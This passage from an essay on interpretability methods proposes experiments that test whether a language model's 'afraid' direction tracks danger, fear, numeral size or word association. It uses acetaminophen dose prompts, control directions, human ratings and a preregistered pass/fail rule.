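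Doing this at one layer might not be enough, since later layers could write the same information along the direction again. For the pain direction, Tagliabue and colleagues altered every part of the model that writes to the activations so that none could write along that direction at any depth, with a random direction as a control. The same method would suit "afraid" if the researchers then restored its average reading.

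If the warning keeps rising with the dose after the probe's direction is removed, the model may still be using information about danger. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a simple example in which an activation (y, y) stores the same quantity twice and a probe reads only the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y as well as before. In small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, Jiang removed one direction and found that new probes were as accurate as the originals. He then kept removing directions until no linear probe could do better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy on the task when he did this, but less than 3 per cent when he removed random subspaces of the same size.

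For the Tylenol prompts, removing only the "afraid" direction tests whether the dose affects the model's output through that direction. To test whether the model needs any information about danger, researchers would have to keep removing directions until no new probe could distinguish safe from dangerous doses.

Both the swap and the removal can mislead if the direction combines something that the dose changes with something that affects the reply. Suppose the activation has two numbers. The dose raises the first from 1 to 6 and leaves the second at 0, but this part of the reply depends only on the second. If the "afraid" direction is (0.6, 0.8), the reading rises from 0.6 to 3.6. Swapping the high-dose reading into the low-dose activation gives (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 2.4). The second number is no longer 0, so the reply changes, although no real dose would change it this way. Jiang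 cites Makelov and colleagues, who found that interventions in actual models can change the output through such a normally inactive route.

Splitting the direction into features, as Tiwari and colleagues did with the truth probe, would help to detect this. Researchers would look for features that change between 2,000 and 8,000 mg and swap only those. If the warning changes as much as it did when they swapped the whole "afraid" component, the dose probably acts through that part of the direction. If the warning hardly changes, the first result came from features that don't change with the dose.

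## What experiment would separate the explanations?

A single evaluation could combine most of the comparisons described so far. It would start from the following sentence about acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol: "I took {dose} of acetaminophen in total over the past {hour / week}." Researchers would vary the dose, its notation, the substance and the period, mainly to test whether the number's effect on the "afraid" reading depends on the situation.

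### The prompts

The experiment should use doses that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous. UPMC's *How Much Acetaminophen Can I Take?* (2023), a US hospital group's advice page, allows adults up to 1,000 mg of acetaminophen every four to six hours. The FDA, the US drug regulator, sets the maximum at 4,000 mg in 24 hours. Brennan (2015) explains in *FDA Amends Liver Warning Labeling Guidance for Some OTC Drugs Containing Acetaminophen* that some products have a lower daily maximum. A prompt with 3,500 mg would therefore have no clear right answer. Using two doses within the single-dose limit and two far above the daily maximum avoids this problem.

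| Dose | In words | In grams | In 500 mg tablets | Daily average over a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mg | five hundred mg | 0.5 g | 1 | 71 mg |
| 1,000 mg | one thousand mg | 1 g | 2 | 143 mg |
| 8,000 mg | eight thousand mg | 8 g | 16 | 1,143 mg |
| 16,000 mg | sixteen thousand mg | 16 g | 32 | 2,286 mg |

People naturally state doses in tablets, and a Government of Canada leaflet (2016) gives the daily maximum as eight 500 mg tablets. Even 16,000 mg averages less than 3,000 mg a day over a week (last column). Changing "hour" to "week" therefore brings both overdoses within the limits on the labels, although the user could still have taken too much on one of the days.

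The word "hour" or "week" comes after the dose and the drug. Attention carries information only forwards, so the model's activations before that word must be identical in the two versions. If the readings before it differ, the researchers' code has a mistake.

The evaluation also needs prompts about an invented medicine, here called brelotam, that state its daily limit as either 1,000 or 100,000 mg, and a harmless prompt about milligrams of salt in bread dough. All of these should match the wording of the acetaminophen prompt as closely as possible. Scherbakov and colleagues did this when they compared Tylenol with steps, but their ibuprofen prompt left out both the cheerful opening and the request for more, so it differed from the steps prompt in more than the substance.

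None of these prompts separates fear from danger. Researchers could test the difference with "I sing my first solo tonight in front of {5 / 5,000} people", where the larger audience is more frightening but hardly more dangerous.

There are 32 acetaminophen prompts (4 doses × 4 notations × 2 periods). Brelotam adds eight, salt adds four and the solo adds two, for a total of 46. Each prompt has ten wordings, with a different invented name in each wording, so the full set has 460 prompts.

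### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how the "afraid" reading should change if it tracks the size of the numeral, word associations, the danger of the situation, or fear. Predictions in bold differ from the danger prediction.

| Change to the prompt | Size of the numeral | Word association | Danger | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 16,000 mg of acetaminophen, past hour | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
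| 500 to 16,000 mg of acetaminophen, past week | **Rises** | **Rises** | Nearly flat | Nearly flat |
| 1,000 mg to 16 g of acetaminophen, past hour | **Falls** | **Unclear** | Rises | Rises |
| "16,000 mg" to "sixteen thousand mg" | No change | **Probably falls** | No change | No change |
| 500 to 16,000 mg of salt in bread dough | **Rises** | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| 500 to 16,000 mg of brelotam, limit of 1,000 mg | Rises | **Flat or rises** | Rises | Rises |
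| 500 to 16,000 mg of brelotam, limit of 100,000 mg | **Rises** | **Same as with the lower limit** | Flat | Flat |
| Solo for 5 people to solo for 5,000 | **Rises** | **Probably rises** | Flat | **Rises** |

Anthropic's experiment corresponds to the top row, where all four explanations predict a rise. The change from 1,000 mg to 16 g is the strongest test of whether the probe responds to the numeral's size, because the numeral shrinks by a factor of 62.5 while the dose grows by a factor of 16.

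The predictions for word association are the least certain. People who write about taking a painkiller for a week may usually be calm, so associations could also keep the reading flat in the second row. Brelotam avoids this problem because it appears in no text with either limit. Only the solo prompt distinguishes danger from fear, so the researchers would need several more like it, such as prompts about a wedding speech or a driving test.

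### Control tasks and selectivity

If a probe passes these tests, one still has to ask how easily a probe without the right information could have passed. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to answer this for trained probes. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 labels. For the control task, they drew a random label for every word in the vocabulary and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated

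selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could also memorise most of the control labels. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the network to ten hidden units, its accuracy hardly changed and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

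Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier for the probe to use word identity as a shortcut.

Suppose researchers trained a probe to sort the dose prompts into safe and dangerous. For a control task, they would toss a coin for each of the four numerals and give all prompts with that numeral the same label, whatever the substance or period. A probe that scored 92 per cent on the real task and 88 per cent on the control would have a selectivity of 4 points. A probe that scored 90 and 55 per cent would have a selectivity of 35 points and would be the better probe, despite its lower accuracy. With only four numerals, there are 16 possible sets of coin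 tosses, of which one matches the real division between small and large doses and another exactly reverses it, so the researchers should average over several sets.

Two papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, though in English it can be either. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to ignore context, which makes it unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity could also rank probing methods wrongly. Its own method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one, so it looked like the least selective method, although the study's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes entirely from the probe, since the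 activations may contain information that helps with the task.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an AUC that was higher on average by 0.284 in a Llama model and by 0.263 in a Qwen model of similar size. For the dose prompts, researchers could shuffle "safe" and "dangerous" among prompts that share a numeral, so that recognising the numeral would not help a real probe beat its control.

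#### Adapting the idea to a direction built from stories

Anthropic's "afraid" direction was built from stories, so it cannot have been fitted to the labels of the dose prompts. It can still respond to those prompts for the wrong reason, and a control should show how large such a response can be. One control is to shuffle the emotion labels among the stories within each topic, then build new directions by the usual method. These directions come from the same model and stories but represent no emotion. After averaging, they mostly reflect chance variation between stories, which follows the main ways the model's activations vary. They should therefore be a stricter test than directions of random numbers.

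The equivalent of selectivity is then

effect for "afraid" − average size of the effect for control directions,

with all directions scaled to the same length. The effect here is how much more the reading rises with the dose over an hour than over a week. If it is 0.05 for "afraid" and typically 0.04 in either direction for the controls, only 0.01 is left. If the controls typically show an effect of 0.005, 0.045 is left.

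### A precedent with human judgments

These controls show whether the effect is unusual for a direction in that model, but not whether its size matches people's sense of the situation. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for the plausibility of events. They used four categories, shown here with ways of chilling a drink: probable (using ice), improbable (using snow), impossible (using fire) and inconceivable (using yesterday). For each pair of categories, they averaged the difference between matched sentences' activations at the final full stop.

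Lepori and colleagues built the directions from one dataset and tested them on three others. Some test pairs had the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, the inconceivable sentence contained the word more closely related to the rest of the sentence. For example, it had a microscope fund scientific research instead of a traveller. These pairs are hard to classify by word association. For comparison, the researchers classified the sentences by the probability the model assigned to them, by the main directions of variation in ordinary text, and by random directions.

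In models with at least two billion parameters, the plausibility directions matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories. They were also the only method that reliably handled both kinds of difficult pair. Results in smaller models were mixed.

Lepori and colleagues then used the readings to predict how people had classified each sentence. For each one, they fitted a statistical model to the readings along three directions and people's answers for all the other sentences, then predicted the answers for the sentence left out. Three of their examples resemble a numerical template, but the unit changes instead of the number. The table shows the actual share of people who called each event possible and the share predicted using Gemma 2 9B.

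| Someone is about to stay awake for | From plausibility directions | From sentence probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.94 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 5 days | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 5 years | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Predictions from the plausibility directions fall as the unit grows, and so do people's answers, but predictions from sentence probability hardly change. The numeral is 5 in every row, so its size can't explain the fall. However, the researchers chose these examples as illustrations, and "awake for 5 years" may just be an unusual phrase. Better evidence comes from whole datasets, where the plausibility directions predicted people's answers more accurately than the other methods did, and also better predicted which sentences people would disagree about.

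Lepori and colleagues also compared the readings with people's ratings of other properties. The direction separating probable from improbable events correlated strongly with how likely people thought an event was, and less with the other ratings. But the direction separating improbable from impossible events correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, grammaticality and how easy the event was to imagine, so it remained unclear what this direction represents.

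#### Ratings for the dose prompts

The same could happen with "afraid" if the most frightening prompts are also the most dangerous and urgent. Before running any model, the researchers should therefore have people rate each prompt for danger, urgency, and how afraid a typical person in the writer's place would be. The raters should see the relevant label limits with each prompt, since many won't know them. If danger and fear correlate at 0.95 across the prompts, probe readings can't distinguish them well, and the set needs more prompts like the solo.

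With ratings that differ enough, one can fit

reading = baseline for the template + a × log(number) + b × rated danger + c × rated fear.

If a is large and the others are near zero, the probe responds to the size of the number. If b is large and c is near zero, "danger" is a better name for the direction than "afraid".

The ratings also provide a realistic target for the probe's readings. People may find 16,000 mg only slightly more frightening than 8,000 mg, and if so, the readings should level off between those doses. Noise in the ratings limits how closely even a perfect probe can match them. If ratings from new people would correlate with the originals at 0.8, a perfect probe could be expected to correlate with the originals at only about √0.8, or 0.89.

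### A precedent for testing generalisation

Li and Kim had a similar problem with grammaticality, because ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable and hard to understand. They argued that a probe for grammaticality should work across grammatical rules but not detect other properties that tend to accompany grammatical sentences. They tested this in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

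They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of null probes and the difference was at least five percentage points. They built the null probes in the same way, but from sentences with shuffled labels. To choose the five-point threshold, they built probes at the word just before a sentence became ungrammatical, where there was nothing to detect. The accuracy of those probes differed from the null by between −2.62 and 1.65 points.

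On average, 55.9 per cent of probes built from one grammatical dataset succeeded when tested on grammatical datasets. Excluding tests within the same grammatical phenomenon lowered success at the end of the sentence by only 2.2 points on average. When Li and Kim tested grammaticality probes on properties such as truth, plausibility and emotional arousal, 11.2 per cent succeeded. When they tested probes for those properties on grammaticality, 11.5 per cent succeeded. The probes were therefore not perfectly specific, but they transferred far more often between grammatical rules than to other properties.

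Li and Kim also tried to make the probes fail. In one test, they built the probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should have failed on ordinary sentences, but accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model. In another test, they subtracted from each grammaticality direction the part it shared with directions for other properties, and the probes worked about as well as before. To check this method, they subtracted the average of 26 other grammaticality directions instead, and the probes stopped working.

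The equivalent test for fear is to try "afraid" on many frightening quantities, such as dose, ice thickness and audience size, and on quantities that are unpleasant in other ways. For example, "Nobody has emptied this bin for {1 / 30} days" should affect "disgusted" more than "afraid". Researchers could also subtract the "sad" and "disgusted" directions from "afraid" and rerun the dose prompts. If the rise disappears, it came from something that the unpleasant emotions share. As in Li and Kim's check, subtracting "scared" and "terrified" should remove most of the rise either way.

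### The main test

The main test measures whether the number's effect depends on the situation. For acetaminophen, the researchers would subtract the rise over the past week from the rise over the past hour:

interaction = (reading for 16,000 mg − reading for 500 mg, past hour) − (reading for 16,000 mg − reading for 500 mg, past week).

If the reading rises by 0.06 for the hour and 0.01 for the week, the interaction is the difference, 0.05. Any constant effect of the larger numeral or the changed word cancels out, as in the earlier example with a patient's weight. Hong's pass marks for Llama did not include this comparison, because they only required each reading to move in the expected direction within a single template.

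The interaction can be zero even when the probe takes the limit into account. Suppose the reading follows the logarithm of the ratio of dose to limit. The third column gives the resulting values for brelotam.

| Dose | Limit | Logarithm of dose ÷ limit | The same, counting anything within the limit as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mg | 1,000 mg | −0.3 | 0 |
| 16,000 mg | 1,000 mg | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 500 mg | 100,000 mg | −2.3 | 0 |
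| 16,000 mg | 100,000 mg | −0.8 | 0 |

The reading in the third column rises by 1.5 at both limits, so the interaction is zero. In the last column, which is closer to how danger works, the reading rises by 1.2 at the lower limit and does not change at the higher one. The researchers should therefore also check whether the reading for 16,000 mg falls when the stated limit rises. If it does and the interaction is zero, the probe may be tracking the amount relative to the limit without tracking when the amount becomes dangerous. If the probe responded to the size of any numeral in the prompt, the reading would rise instead.

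#### Held-out templates

Researchers will need some of the prompts to choose which layer and token to read, so the final test should use different ones. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) tested probes that recovered relations between people, objects or places from descriptions such as "Amelia is the mother of James". The probes performed worse when the names or the phrases for the relations were new, a drop that tests using only familiar names and phrases would have missed.

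Two other features of Diego-Simón and colleagues' design would suit the dose prompts. They described the same relations in many random orders and took readings from a list of names at the end of the prompt, where the order was fixed. For brelotam, the limit could come before the dose in half the wordings and after it in the rest, with every prompt ending in the same question. The researchers also ran untrained copies of the model, which scored near zero. If directions built in an untrained model responded to the dose prompts as strongly as those in the trained one, the response could not be due to anything the model had learned.

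The researchers could use the acetaminophen, brelotam and salt prompts to choose the settings, then run the final test on 24 new templates. One might be "The ice on the lake is {2 / 40} cm thick, and my daughter is about to {skate on / photograph} it." The larger number makes skating safer but hardly matters for a photograph. For templates like this, the researchers would reverse the sign of the readings before averaging.

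Each template counts as one observation, however many wordings it has. With 24 templates, a standard test at the 5 per cent level has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average interaction 0.6 times its standard deviation across templates. With six templates, as in Hong's experiment, the chance would be about 20 to 25 per cent.

#### Several models

A result from one model could reflect that model's training, especially if researchers choose the most promising model after a trial run. Four models from at least three families would be a reasonable minimum. The researchers could also use stories generated by two different models, as van der Ben and colleagues did, to help separate properties of the model being tested from properties of the stories.

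Li and Kim included only models that preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones more often than chance. Similarly, the researchers here should first ask each model directly whether the amounts in the prompts are safe. They could require 90 per cent correct answers and report separately on models that score lower.

### A rule for failure

The researchers should publish the prompts, the expected signs and the scoring code before they take any readings. Hollowell's advance plan for comparing six Gemma models required a difference of at least 0.15 between correlations, about one standard error with 45 rated emotions. But Hollowell settled some details of the scoring after each model's measurements were available, though before comparing the models. Publishing the code first would prevent such late decisions.

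Let R be the rise with the number in the risky version of a template (the past hour, or skating) and H the rise in the harmless version (the past week, or a photograph). The rule could use the quantity

R/2 − H,

which is positive when the harmless version produces less than half the rise of the risky one. If R is 0.06 and H is 0.01, it is 0.02. If H is 0.05, it is −0.02, and most of the rise has nothing to do with the risk. The half is a judgment, but it leaves room for harmless versions that are still slightly worrying.

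For each model, the researchers would average this quantity over the held-out templates and calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Result in one model | Verdict |
|---|---|
| R no larger than for 95% of the control directions | Fail |
| R larger than that, and the whole interval below zero | Fail |
| R larger than that, and the whole interval above zero | Pass |
| R larger than that, and the interval includes zero | Undecided |

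The last row matters because a small or noisy experiment would otherwise count as evidence against the probe.

Testing four models also gives four chances to pass by luck. The Holm correction, which Hollowell used, as did Khan and colleagues, allows for this. With four models, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/4, or 0.0125, the next below 0.05/3, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first one that misses its threshold. The claim that "afraid" tracks the situation would stand if at least three of the four models passed after this correction. Otherwise, the researchers would have to withdraw it as a general claim, even if the acetaminophen curve looked perfect in all four.

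Calling the direction "afraid" requires a separate test. Its reading should rise with the size of the audience in the solo prompt, and it should also rise in the other prompts that are frightening but not dangerous. In all of these prompts, it should rise more than the readings for "sad" and "disgusted". A direction that passed the main test but failed this one would track something about the situation other than fear.

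### What the design could not settle

Even passing every test would not establish what the model's representation is. Peiris's objection would still apply, because a direction that matches people's ratings of fear could combine several features of frightening situations. More varied prompts would rule out particular combinations, but others would always remain untested.

The probe may also be responding to the reply the model is about to give, because risky prompts call for warnings and harmless ones usually don't. Taking the reading earlier, at "hour" or "week", might not rule this out, since the model may already be preparing its answer there.

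The evaluation measures only readings, so testing whether the direction affects the advice would still require an intervention such as the swap between doses.

A failure would also leave questions open, because the model might represent the danger along a different direction, or in a form that no single direction can capture. Whatever the results in open models, only Anthropic could run the evaluation on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because nobody else has access to its activations.

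The invented medicines would also become less useful once researchers publish the prompts, because later models may train on text that mentions brelotam and its limits. Each new round of tests would therefore need new names and numbers.
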